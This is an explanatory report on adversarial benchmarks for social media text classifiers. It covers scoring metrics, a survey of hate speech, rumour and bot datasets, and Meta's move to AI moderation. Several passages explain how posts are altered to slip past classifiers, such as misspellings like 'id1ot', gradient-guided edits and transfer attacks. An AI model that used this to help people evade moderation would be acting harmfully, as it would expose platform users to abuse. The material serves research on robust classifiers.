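# Adversarial benchmark datasets for text classifiers on social media

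## What is an adversarial benchmark, and what is said to be missing?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as spam or not spam, hate speech or not. Social media companies use classifiers to check far more posts than any staff could read. Some users try to get forbidden posts past the classifier by misspelling them, rewording them or padding them with harmless text. An adversarial benchmark is a shared collection of such altered texts, with an agreed scoring method, that researchers can use to compare classifiers. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*, Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) surveyed the research on social media text and complained that the field had no standard benchmark of this kind.

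### Training and testing a classifier

Developers collect posts, and people called annotators give each one a label, such as "abusive" or "not abusive". Most of the labelled posts go into a training set, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A program can do well on the training posts just by memorising them, so developers keep the remaining posts out of training and measure the program on those, which are called the test set.

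For each post, the classifier usually produces a score, say between 0 and 1, rather than a plain yes or no. The people who run the classifier choose a threshold, and any score above it counts as a positive decision.

Imagine a test set of 1,000 posts, of which annotators labelled 100 abusive. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags 120 posts. Eighty of those are abusive and 40 are harmless, and another 20 abusive posts slip past. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are abusive, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of abusive posts that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Researchers often combine the two into one number, F1:

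F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That gives 0.73 in this case. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a classifier must do well on both to get a good F1. A program that flagged all 1,000 posts would have perfect recall but a precision of 10%, giving an F1 of only 0.18.

The same test gives two error rates. The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts missed (20%), and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts flagged (40 out of 900, or about 4%). Accuracy, the share of all posts judged correctly, is 94%, only four percentage points higher than a program would score by flagging nothing.

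If the company now raises the threshold to 0.8, the classifier might flag only 60 posts, 54 of them abusive. Precision would rise to 90% and recall would drop to 54%, although the program and the posts are the same. A company that publishes only its precision therefore leaves out what share of the abusive posts its classifier catches.

### Adversarial examples

Say the comment "You are an idiot" gets a score of 0.83, and the platform removes it. The user changes one character and writes "You are an id1ot". Anyone who reads English still sees the insult. The training set, though, may have held thousands of posts with "idiot" and none with "id1ot", so the word that did most to raise the score no longer counts for much. The score falls to 0.41 and the comment stays up. (The scores here are invented, but the mechanism is real.)

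The second comment is an adversarial example, which is a text altered so that a classifier changes its decision while a human reader would still give the text its original label. The original comment is the seed. The model the example is meant to fool is the attacked classifier, which many papers call the "victim".

The definition also fits in symbols. Let f(x) be the classifier's decision on a text x, and h(x) the label that a careful human reader would give it. Start from a seed x that the classifier gets right, so f(x) = h(x). An altered text x′ is an adversarial example if

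f(x′) ≠ f(x) and h(x′) = h(x).

The second condition, label preservation, rules out edits that change what the correct label should be. If the user changes "idiot" to "idealist", the comment also gets past the classifier, but this time the classifier is right. A computer can check the first condition in a fraction of a second, but people have to check the second. The definition also makes every example specific to a particular model. If a classifier still flags "id1ot", the altered comment is not an adversarial example for that classifier.

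In their survey, Alsmadi and colleagues sort attacks by the size of the unit that changes. Character-level attacks add, delete or swap characters within a word, as in "id1ot". Word-level attacks replace a word with an equivalent, such as a synonym. Sentence-level attacks add, delete or paraphrase whole sentences. Some attacks mix these levels, though in 2021 Alsmadi and colleagues considered such mixtures largely unexplored. They rate word-level changes as harder to notice and defend against than character-level ones. One reason is that a spelling corrector can undo a typo but not the substitution of a correctly spelled synonym.

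Researchers took many of these methods from image recognition, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. Letters are discrete, so a reader can see any change to a text, and researchers need another standard for a "small" change. Strict requirements on grammar and meaning keep the altered text natural, but Alsmadi and colleagues point out that these requirements also weaken the attack by leaving fewer possible replacements.

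Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and can use the gradient to estimate which change would most increase the classifier's error. HotFlip, an early white-box method, chooses single-character changes this way. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and has to query the model repeatedly. DeepWordBug, for example, ranks words by their influence on the output, then makes simple changes to the most influential ones.

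Most black-box attackers in research papers can see the classifier's score, while an ordinary user of a platform learns only whether a post stays up. But adversarial examples that fool one model often fool another, so an attacker can develop them on their own model and try them elsewhere. Researchers call this a transfer attack when they use it as a test. Keeping a classifier's internals secret is therefore only a partial defence.

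### Meta's move to AI moderation

How much this matters depends on how heavily platforms rely on automated systems, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has been relying on them much more. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that had supplied human moderators, and describes the new tools as built on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to process and produce language. As part of its case for the change, Meta listed scams and illicit drug sales, where "adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics", among the work better suited to technology, and said that the new systems could adapt to rapidly changing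 code words, emoji meanings and slang.

The change was quick. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, and the company planned to raise that to nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, drawing on the same report, dates the replacement of the first half to 2025. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued in 2020 that automated moderation must be temporary. The title of York and McSherry's (2026) article for the group, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, shows its position by July 2026.

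Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, which means that eight or nine of every hundred items Meta acted on had not broken its rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that Meta mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that users produced in a quarter of 2025. The two figures cover different periods, but they look so far apart mainly because the first is measured against the content Meta acted on and the second against everything users posted. Even 0.1% of a hundred billion posts is a hundred million. Meta also acknowledged that a bug had more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

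Neither figure is much use for judging evasion. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples content it has already acted on and has people label it as violating or not. Disguised posts that get past the system never enter that sample, so precision could hold steady, or even improve, while more of them got through. Meta separately estimates prevalence, meaning how common violating content is on its platforms. It reports, for example, that the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between late 2025 and mid-2026, and credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. Prevalence can reflect missed posts, but it does not separate disguised posts from those the system missed for other reasons.

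Meta also compares its AI systems with people. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much violating adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The average gains across tests were smaller, with 13% fewer mistakes than humans and 10% more violations found. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says it compares each model with its most experienced reviewers and requires the model to meet "specific accuracy benchmarks" before deployment. Meta does not give the required accuracy or describe the test posts, so an outsider cannot tell whether anyone tried to fool the models.

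heise online reports criticism from within Meta that the rollout was too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless content, and that the company lacked adequate metrics for how well they performed. Meta rejects the criticism. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken After Moving to* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that "skeleton teams" were left to moderate the platforms, and that the AI often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts it should have left alone. Meta answered with the 13% and 10% figures and noted that users can appeal. Meta says that people make the final decision when a user contests a disabled account, but *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often through more AI.

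The employees are anonymous and offer impressions rather than error rates, so their accounts cannot overturn Meta's averages. Both could be right, though, because a system can make fewer mistakes overall while doing worse on satire, smaller languages or posts written to deceive it. Settling the matter would take a test on those posts, with the texts and scoring open to outsiders.

### The complaint about benchmarks

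Alsmadi and colleagues said the research field lacked such a test. They reviewed attacks and defences in six areas: rumours, satire, clickbait and spam, hate speech, misinformation, and sentiment analysis (working out whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion). Near the end, their long list of research challenges includes a three-sentence entry on the lack of standard benchmark datasets "with proper collection of adversarial examples". The list also includes the lack of standard quality metrics.

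Those two entries contain three complaints, which need different remedies. The simplest is that there are too many datasets. If every team trains and tests on its own choice of posts, nobody can rank the results. For example, the survey reports a 40% success rate for TrollHunter-Evader, an attack on a detector of misinformation on Twitter, and a 94% success rate for MALCOM, an attack that generates comments to mislead fake news detectors. These rates don't show that MALCOM is the stronger attack, because the posts and the attacked classifiers differ, and papers calculate success in different ways. Researchers could fix part of this by agreeing on which existing datasets to use.

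The complaint that there are too few hard datasets concerns altered posts. Labelled collections of ordinary posts are plentiful, but the survey calls for more collections of altered posts in which people have confirmed that each text still deserves its label. It notes that several large datasets exist for common language tasks, and calls for new ones for more challenging social media applications. Agreement alone would not fill this gap, because somebody has to build the collection and pay people to check it. The collection would also need benign controls, meaning harmless texts, because without them a classifier that flagged every post would appear to resist every attack.

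Alsmadi and colleagues list many measures for scoring attacks. Some researchers report the accuracy of the attacked classifier. Others report how similar the altered text is to the original, for which they may use BLEU (which counts overlapping runs of words), the distance between numerical representations of the two texts, or the opinions of human readers. Two teams could therefore attack the same classifier with the same posts and publish results that cannot be compared directly. The underlying question, which Alsmadi and colleagues call a core one, is how to measure a change to a text. Counting characters can understate a change in meaning, since "unkind" is only two characters longer than "kind" but means the opposite.

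All three complaints are plausible, and the survey draws on wide enough reading that its judgement deserves some weight, but it asserts the gap without measuring it. It does not count how many papers share a dataset, check how many published adversarial examples keep their labels, or score one attack with several metrics to see how much the results vary. Its own tables offer a little evidence against the idea that every team uses different datasets, since two of the three hate speech papers listed used the same four. The survey also dates from 2021, when the attacked classifiers were mostly far smaller than the language models that Meta now uses for moderation.

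## Which datasets are used to train and test these classifiers?

In *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024) found 341 papers that had introduced 492 datasets of hateful communication by March 2022. Researchers working on classifiers repeatedly use a much smaller number of datasets, most of which date from between 2015 and 2022.

Anyone who builds such a dataset has to decide where to get the texts, which to keep and who should label them. Choosing the texts is hard because hateful posts are rare. If one post in a thousand is hateful, a team that labels 10,000 random posts will find about ten hateful ones, too few to train a classifier. Most researchers therefore search for posts that are likely to be hateful, so the posts in the dataset depend on what they searched for.

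### Hate speech and abuse

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, built one of the earliest datasets still in use. They first searched Twitter by hand for slurs and other terms that people use about minorities. In the results they noticed terms that often came with abuse, such as the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist remarks. They then collected 136,052 tweets over two months and labelled 16,914 of them: 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist (all written by nine users) and 11,559 as neither.

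A tweet counted as offensive if it met any one of eleven criteria, ranging from using a slur to criticising a minority "without a well founded argument". The authors labelled the tweets themselves, then asked a 25-year-old woman studying gender studies to review their work. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.84 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Most disagreements concerned sexism. For example, the authors had labelled a complaint about "horrible" lemon tarts on the show as sexist, and the reviewer disagreed.

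Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, wanted to separate hate speech from language that is merely offensive. They took a list of terms from Hatebase, a website where users submit words they regard as hate speech, and found 33,458 Twitter users who had used one. They then randomly sampled about 25,000 tweets containing a listed term from those users' 85.4 million tweets. At least three crowd workers (people who do short tasks online for small payments) labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither, and the majority label was used. Workers labelled 76% of the tweets offensive and only 5% hate speech, partly because the list included words such as "bird" and "charlie" that people seldom use hatefully.

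Because so few of the tweets are hateful, a classifier can score well overall and still do poorly on hate speech. Davidson and colleagues' classifier reached an F1 of 0.90 across the three labels, but its F1 on hate speech alone was about 0.51, with a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.61. Some of the labels were also wrong. Workers marked one tweet as hate speech although it objected to a sports team's racist name, and the researchers suspect that the workers skimmed the tweet and saw only the name.

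In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) describe a set of 80,000 tweets that they worked on for eight months. To choose the labels, they started with many terms for abuse and, over several rounds, merged those that crowd workers could not tell apart. The remaining labels were abusive, hateful, spam and normal. The tweets came from a random sample of Twitter, supplemented with tweets that looked likely to be abusive.

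Zampieri and colleagues introduced the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), which labels tweets at three levels, in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (2019). Annotators first decided whether a tweet was offensive, then whether an offensive tweet insulted or threatened someone or merely contained swearing. For insults and threats, they also recorded whether the target was an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation. *SOLID* (2020), which describes a larger successor to OLID, uses the term hate speech only for offence against groups. That applies to 1,152 of the 4,640 offensive tweets in OLID, which has 14,100 tweets in total, by the counts in *Identifying and Categorizing Offensive Language in Social Media* (2021). Half the tweets came from searches for political keywords because, as *Offensive Language Detection on Social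 Media Using XLNet* (2025) explains, political tweets tend to contain more offensive language.

OLID was the official dataset of OffensEval 2019, a competition in which many teams ran their classifiers on the same 860 test tweets, so their scores can be compared directly. But the test set is small, with only 27 tweets labeled as swearing without a target, so misclassifying one of them changes recall for that label by almost four percentage points.

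The main alternative to Twitter was Wikipedia, where editors argue about articles on public talk pages. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had crowd workers label more than 100,000 English comments as personal attacks or not. They then trained a classifier that matched the combined verdict of three crowd workers, and used it to label 63 million more comments. Thain and Dixon's employer Jigsaw, a Google unit concerned with online abuse, later released about 160,000 Wikipedia training comments for a 2018 competition, with six labels that can overlap: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate.

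Civil Comments was a comment system for news websites. When it closed in 2017, its owners released its archive of about two million comments, and Jigsaw had crowd workers label them. Each comment's toxicity score is the share of annotators who called it toxic, so 0.6 means that six in ten did. Several hundred thousand comments are also labeled with the groups they mention, such as women or Muslims. Researchers can use these labels to check whether a classifier flags harmless comments because they mention a certain group.

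Two later datasets record more about each judgement. HateXplain (Mathew and colleagues, 2021) has about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated network popular with the far right. *AEGIS* (2026) reports that three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, named the group it targeted, and marked the words behind their decision. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.61. Coverage of the groups is very uneven. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three most frequent groups account for 44.4% of the labelled cases and the ten least frequent for 2.7%.

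For the other set, Measuring Hate Speech, Kennedy and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, collected nearly 40,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Annotators answered ten graded questions about each comment and a yes-or-no question about hate speech. According to *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), the resulting scale runs from strong counterspeech to genocidal hate speech and corrects for some annotators being harsher than others. Testing a yes-or-no classifier on these comments requires first choosing a cut-off on the scale.

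### Rumours and misinformation

People can usually recognise an insult by reading it, but they cannot tell from a tweet alone whether a bridge has collapsed, so researchers who study misinformation use verdicts from journalists and fact-checkers. These researchers also define "rumour" in different ways. Alsmadi and colleagues list three definitions, of which the most common is a statement that is unverified when posted, so a rumour can turn out to be true.

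Zubiaga and colleagues built the PHEME dataset from widely shared tweets about breaking news and the replies to them. Journalists marked which of the shared tweets were rumours. The most common version covers five events, including the 2014 hostage siege in Sydney and the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. Of its 5,802 tweets, 1,972 are rumours. Twitter15 and Twitter16, which Ma and colleagues released in 2017, are smaller and have four labels: true rumour, false rumour, unverified rumour and non-rumour. The verdicts come from websites that investigate rumours, such as Snopes.

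LIAR, also from 2017, has 12,836 short statements that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire". Most come from speeches, interviews and campaign material, so LIAR contains few social media posts. FakeNewsNet links news articles to the tweets that shared them. A small part of it takes its labels from PolitiFact. The rest, roughly 22,000 articles, takes them from Gossip Cop, a site that checked celebrity gossip, and many researchers use this part on its own. A "fake news detector" in a research paper may therefore have been trained mostly on celebrity gossip. BODEGA, a later shared benchmark, also tests misinformation classifiers on existing collections.

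### Bots and spam

Researchers who study bots (automated accounts) usually label whole accounts. Cresci and colleagues published two such datasets. The 2015 dataset contains genuine Twitter accounts and fake followers, many of which the researchers bought. The 2017 dataset adds several groups of spambots, including accounts that promoted an Italian politician and others that advertised products on Amazon.

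TwiBot-20 has 11,826 accounts that crowd workers labelled as human or bot, and many more unlabelled neighbours in the follower network. TwiBot-22 has a million labelled accounts, too many to label by hand, so experts labelled 1,000 and the researchers combined automatic rules and classifiers to label the rest.

Bot-detection datasets don't fit research on adversarial text well because they label accounts rather than individual posts. Someone can disguise a bot by changing its profile picture, followers or posting times without changing the text of its posts.

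### Cyberbullying and sentiment

Definitions of cyberbullying usually require repeated attacks on the same person, so one comment may not be enough to judge. *Analyzing Adversarial Strategies and Countermeasures for Cyberbullying Detection*, by Juarez, Abdukhamidov and colleagues, uses two datasets that address this by labelling entire sessions, each made up of a post, its caption and all its comments. One has 2,218 Instagram sessions, which average 70 comments each, and labels 678 of the sessions as bullying. The other has 970 sessions from Vine, a defunct app for six-second videos, and labels 304 as bullying. A third dataset labels 19,994 tweets individually, 3,845 of them as bullying.

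The best-known Twitter dataset for sentiment is Sentiment140, from 2009. Its 1.6 million training tweets were labeled positive if they contained a smiling emoticon and negative if they contained a frowning one, and the emoticons were then deleted. This avoided the cost of paying annotators, but many of the labels are wrong because people also put smiling emoticons on sarcastic tweets.

| Dataset | Source | Size | Labels | Who or what supplied them |
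|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Twitter | 16,914 tweets | Sexist, racist, neither | The authors, with one outside reviewer |
| Davidson and colleagues | Twitter | 24,802 tweets | Hate speech, offensive, neither | Crowd workers |
| Founta and colleagues | Twitter | 80,000 tweets | Abusive, hateful, spam, normal | Crowd workers |
| OLID | Twitter | 14,100 tweets | Offensive or not, type, target | Crowd workers |
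| Wulczyn and colleagues | Wikipedia | Over 100,000 comments | Personal attack or not | Crowd workers |
| Jigsaw 2018 | Wikipedia | About 160,000 training comments | Six overlapping kinds of toxicity | Crowd workers |
| Civil Comments | News websites | About 2 million comments | Share of annotators who said "toxic" | Crowd workers |
| HateXplain | Twitter, Gab | About 20,000 posts | Hate speech, offensive, normal, with target and key words | Crowd workers |
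| Measuring Hate Speech | YouTube, Twitter, Reddit | 39,565 comments | Continuous scale | Crowd workers |
| PHEME (five events) | Twitter | 5,802 tweets | Rumour or not | Journalists |
| Twitter15, Twitter16 | Twitter | 1,490 and 818 tweets | True, false, unverified, non-rumour | Rumour-checking sites |
| LIAR | PolitiFact | 12,836 statements | Six steps of truthfulness | PolitiFact's editors |
| FakeNewsNet | News sites, Twitter | About 23,000 articles | Real, fake | Mainly PolitiFact and Gossip Cop |
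| Cresci 2017 | Twitter | About 14,000 accounts | Genuine, spambot, fake follower | The researchers |
| TwiBot-20 | Twitter | 11,826 labelled accounts | Human, bot | Crowd workers |
| TwiBot-22 | Twitter | 1 million accounts | Human, bot | Experts for 1,000, programs for the rest |
| Instagram, Vine | Instagram, Vine | 2,218 and 970 sessions | Bullying or not | Crowd workers |
| Sentiment140 | Twitter | 1.6 million training tweets | Positive, negative | Emoticons |

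### The datasets in attack studies

Researchers studying attacks had used only a few of these datasets when Alsmadi and colleagues wrote their survey. The survey's tables on individual applications have fifteen entries. Two of the three hate speech studies used the same four datasets, three from Twitter and one from Wikipedia, and the third collected its own data. The rumour studies used PHEME, Twitter15 and Twitter16, among others, plus posts from the Chinese network Weibo. GossipCop appears in both the table on clickbait and spam and the table on misinformation.

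All three sentiment studies used IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews, and one also used business reviews from Yelp. The labels come from the reviewers' star ratings. A fourth study, in the misinformation table, also used IMDB, making it the most frequent dataset in these tables even though the survey is about social media. Fifteen entries are too few to describe the field, but they suggest that attack researchers picked datasets already familiar from other work on language.

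The choice of dataset matters because film reviews are a poor substitute for social media posts. The reviews average a couple of hundred words, while the tweets in the cyberbullying set average about 13. Juarez and colleagues did use social media text, attacking nine kinds of classifier on data from Instagram, Vine and Twitter. They found that changing single characters worked better against short, simple texts such as tweets, where one damaged word can be a large part of the text the classifier relies on.

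### What the reviews count

Several other teams have reviewed datasets for hate speech and related kinds of abuse. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, examined 75 hate speech datasets in eight widely spoken languages. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, examined 135 datasets in 36 languages, and Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, read 140 publications on toxic content. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) is narrower and covers 28 datasets with English text, all suitable for classifiers that can give a post several labels.

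| Review | Scope | Languages | English | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 492 datasets | 49 | 61% | 55% |
| Tonneau and colleagues | 75 datasets | 8 | 39% | 64% |
| Wang and colleagues | 135 datasets | 36 | Most common | 52% |
| Shahi and Majchrzak | 140 publications | 32 | Over 100 appearances | Main source |
| *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* | 28 datasets | English, some with others | 100% | 43% |

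The totals overlap, so adding them would count many datasets twice. Twitter ranks first in all five reviews. In Yu and colleagues' count, YouTube comes second with only 11% of datasets, followed by Facebook with 10%. Shahi and Majchrzak attribute Twitter's lead mainly to how easily researchers could get its data before it became X. They point out that TikTok, Reddit and Bluesky have grown considerably without receiving the same attention.

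The reviews disagree about whether English's share of datasets has fallen. Tonneau and colleagues found that it fell from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023, while Wang and colleagues found no decline. Yu and colleagues put the share at 61%, even though Tonneau and colleagues left out most other languages, which should have made their figure for English higher. The difference is most likely due to how the teams searched. Tonneau and colleagues ran a separate web search for each language and kept only hate speech datasets they could obtain, whereas Yu and colleagues searched academic databases for many kinds of abuse. Even Yu and colleagues found that, after 2018, the less common languages together gained almost as many new datasets each year as English.

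English datasets also don't represent all English speakers equally. Tonneau and colleagues could identify the author's home country for only 8% of the posts in the English datasets. Most of those authors were in the United States and Britain, though the exact proportions are uncertain. One abbreviation of "Pakistani" is neutral in Pakistan but a racial slur in Britain, so an annotator who knows only one of the two countries will mislabel some of the posts that use it.

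Wang and colleagues, who looked most closely at how researchers build datasets, found that 73 of the 135 datasets relied at least partly on keyword searches. For 78, the creators reported nothing about who the annotators were, and for 69 they reported no quality checks or described them unclearly. Wang and colleagues classed 20 datasets as meant for benchmarking and only three as meant for comparison studies. Their review contains some errors. For example, it classes Civil Comments as synthetic, although the title of the paper it cites mentions "real data".

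Many datasets exist, but few of their creators tried to make results comparable, and researchers disagree about whether they should. Poletto and colleagues reviewed 64 datasets in 2021 and called for shared definitions and benchmarks. Wang and colleagues contrast this with their own view that hate speech has no single correct definition, and that researchers should fit each evaluation to its purpose and state the values behind their labels. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a universal hate speech score, but it is a weaker objection to a shared test of evasion, because a platform that has settled on its own definition still needs to know whether its classifier applies that definition to "id1ot" as well as to "idiot".

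### Newer and synthetic datasets

Old Twitter data is still heavily used. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (October 2026) compares hate speech detection in 14 languages, mostly using tweets from 2016 to 2023. The researchers had 360,494 labelled posts in English but cut every language to about 10,000, half of them hateful, so that English would not score higher merely because it had more training data.

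Most of the new data is in languages other than English. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) describes a dataset of 300,000 texts in English and 12 Indian languages. Some of the texts come from the Indian network ShareChat, and the labels are inconsistent. *AEGIS* describes a dataset of 8,029 Chinese posts with a dictionary of 830 hateful slang terms, which is useful because users often invent new ones.

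Two Persian datasets address particular weaknesses of earlier collections. *ParsHate* (2026) samples 1,000 tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022. To choose half of them, researchers divided an existing hate speech classifier's scores into ten equal ranges and took 50 tweets a year from each. The set therefore includes harmless, borderline and clearly hateful tweets without depending on a list of keywords. However, a hateful tweet that the classifier scores near zero is unlikely to be chosen, because a vast number of harmless tweets score in the same range. *From Triage to Impact* (2026) focuses on recent posts, combining 852 texts from X, all posted after late February 2026, with 348 from older sets.

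Some researchers now use language models to label data. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* mentions a set of English and Norwegian tweets that Meta's Llama 3 labelled. In November 2026 Zhang and colleagues introduced PersonaHate, a dataset in which language models also wrote the texts. They argue that existing datasets are small, tied to particular platforms and uneven in the groups they cover.

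They began with posts from /pol/, a board on the website 4chan known for extreme politics, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o describe the sort of person likely to have written each one. Removing near-duplicates left 257,473 personas, and they added 200,000 general ones from an existing collection. They then selected 2,285 that differed as much as possible, by repeatedly adding the persona furthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen.

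Eight language models wrote the texts. Each model received one request for every combination of 2,285 personas, 34 identity groups and two attitudes (positive and negative), for a total of 155,380 requests per model. Some models complied far more often than others. Claude 3 Haiku produced usable text for 12.3% of the requests, and Llama 3.1 8B for 99.2%. Generating the final 791,283 texts took about $120 in fees and 40 hours on a graphics processor.

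Four language models and two dedicated moderation tools then labelled the texts, and a text counted as hate speech if at least four of the six labelled it hateful. By this rule, 13.9% of the texts were hate speech. From the labelled texts, Zhang and colleagues assembled a training set of 67,452, half of them hateful. The largest group in this set has about 1.17 times as many texts as the smallest, compared with 894 times in HateXplain.

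Training on this set raised Llama 3.1 8B's average F1 on four other hate speech datasets from 70.7% to 78.4%. Zhang and colleagues had also used one of the four, HateXplain, to choose the four-vote rule, so that part of the test was not fully independent.

The researchers also asked three people to label each of 400 texts. The judges agreed with the human majority on 87% of the texts, but they did much better when the people agreed with each other. They matched the human label on 276 of the 281 texts where all three people agreed, and sided with the majority on only about 60% of the 119 texts where the people were divided. People who were asked to guess who had written the texts took 59% of them for human writing.

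PersonaHate is still an ordinary dataset rather than an adversarial one, because its texts were newly written, not altered from existing texts to fool a classifier. Its labelling method would also be risky for disguised posts, since a hateful text that three of the six judges miss is labelled harmless.

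## Why does a classifier that does well on one dataset fail on another?

A classifier is usually tested on posts from the same dataset it was trained on, so both sets of posts come from the same site, were found with the same searches and were labelled by the same annotators. A good score therefore shows only that the classifier can handle more posts of that kind. When researchers test it on a different dataset, its score often drops sharply, even though nobody has altered the posts to fool it.

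Before building PersonaHate, Zhang and colleagues ran four existing hate speech detectors on four datasets, including HateBenchSet, a collection of 7,838 texts written by language models. One of the detectors was Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores in percent.

| Dataset | Detoxify | LFTW-RoBERTa | Cardiff-RoBERTa | Llama Guard 3 |
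|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBenchSet | 75.4 | 79.4 | 82.7 | 85.3 |
| HateXplain | 63.5 | 72.4 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Davidson and colleagues | 73.6 | 82.3 | 90.8 | 75.8 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 71.8 | 66.7 | 68.8 | 55.5 |

Detoxify comes last on three of the four datasets and first on the other. Llama Guard 3 comes first on two and last on Measuring Hate Speech. A researcher who used only one of these datasets could have named any of three detectors as the best, depending on which dataset they chose.

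### Different definitions

A classifier can apply one definition of hate speech correctly and still score poorly on a dataset labeled with another. In *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (2020), Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner compared the definitions behind six English datasets and found that the same word often had different meanings. In HatEval, a set of 9,000 tweets from a 2019 competition on hate against women and immigrants, "aggression" is a kind of hate speech. In TRAC, a set of Facebook posts, it covers any aggressive text, including satire and insincere politeness. A classifier that learned "aggression" from TRAC would flag many posts that don't count as aggressive under HatEval's definition.

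In some datasets, the labels also contradict the dataset's own definitions. In Jigsaw's 2018 Wikipedia comments, insults and obscenity are supposed to be types of toxicity, but Fortuna and colleagues found 301 insults and 317 obscene comments without the "toxic" label. These are a small share of the roughly 16,000 comments with at least one label.

One study compared public datasets by giving equivalent categories a common name and representing each category by the average of its messages' word vectors (lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together). It concluded that researchers use many definitions for equivalent concepts, which makes most of the datasets incompatible. The written definitions support this conclusion better than the word vectors, which are weak evidence because they also reflect topic. Two teams with identical definitions would get different averages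 if one collected tweets about football and the other collected tweets about immigration.

Researchers who compare datasets usually reduce the labels to "hateful" and "not hateful", but they do this in different ways. HateXplain has a middle category for offensive posts. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) counts those posts as hateful, which makes 59% of the dataset hateful. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) leave them out in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, and 41% of their test posts are hateful. *When Does Hate Transfer?* treats everything except hate speech as non-hate in its own datasets.

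The effect on Davidson and colleagues' tweets is even larger. Annotators had labelled only 5% of them hate speech. Shubeli and colleagues added to the hate speech class every offensive tweet that at least one annotator had called hate speech, and dropped the other offensive tweets. In their version, 53% of the test tweets are labelled hateful. Shubeli and colleagues acknowledge that their results on this dataset partly measure how well classifiers detect offensive language.

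*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) compared how five platforms and five international or civil society organisations define hate speech. It found that all ten definitions describe hostility towards a protected group but differ on what counts as hate speech.

Platforms also change their hate speech rules, so a label from 2017 may no longer match any platform's current rule. In *Would it stay up?*, Karg uses an archive of platform rules to follow the hate speech rules of nine platforms from 2022 to 2026. Truth Social has no hate speech rule, so Karg uses its general guidelines instead. Karg counts a new version only if it changes what the rule prohibits or allows, and finds 29 versions, which implies about 20 changes. Karg's site also shows how an AI model judges a chosen statement under each version. These judgements apply the written rules, so they may differ from what the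 platforms actually remove, and the model misreads vague rules. For example, it classified a statement criticising immigration policy as banned under Snapchat's rule, although Karg had written the statement as an example of something that should stay up.

### How researchers chose the posts

When researchers build a dataset by searching for hateful posts, a classifier trained on it may learn to recognise the topic of the search instead of the abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found a clear case of this in the tweets Waseem and Hovy collected.

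They trained and tested the same simple classifier on six datasets, and also estimated what share of the abusive posts in each contained an openly abusive word. The classifier generally did worse where that share was low, since sarcasm and stereotypes are harder to spot than swearing. Waseem and Hovy's dataset was the exception. Only 44% of its abusive tweets contained an abusive word, yet the classifier reached an F1 of 80.5%. (This is macro F1, the average of the F1 for abusive posts and the F1 for the others.)

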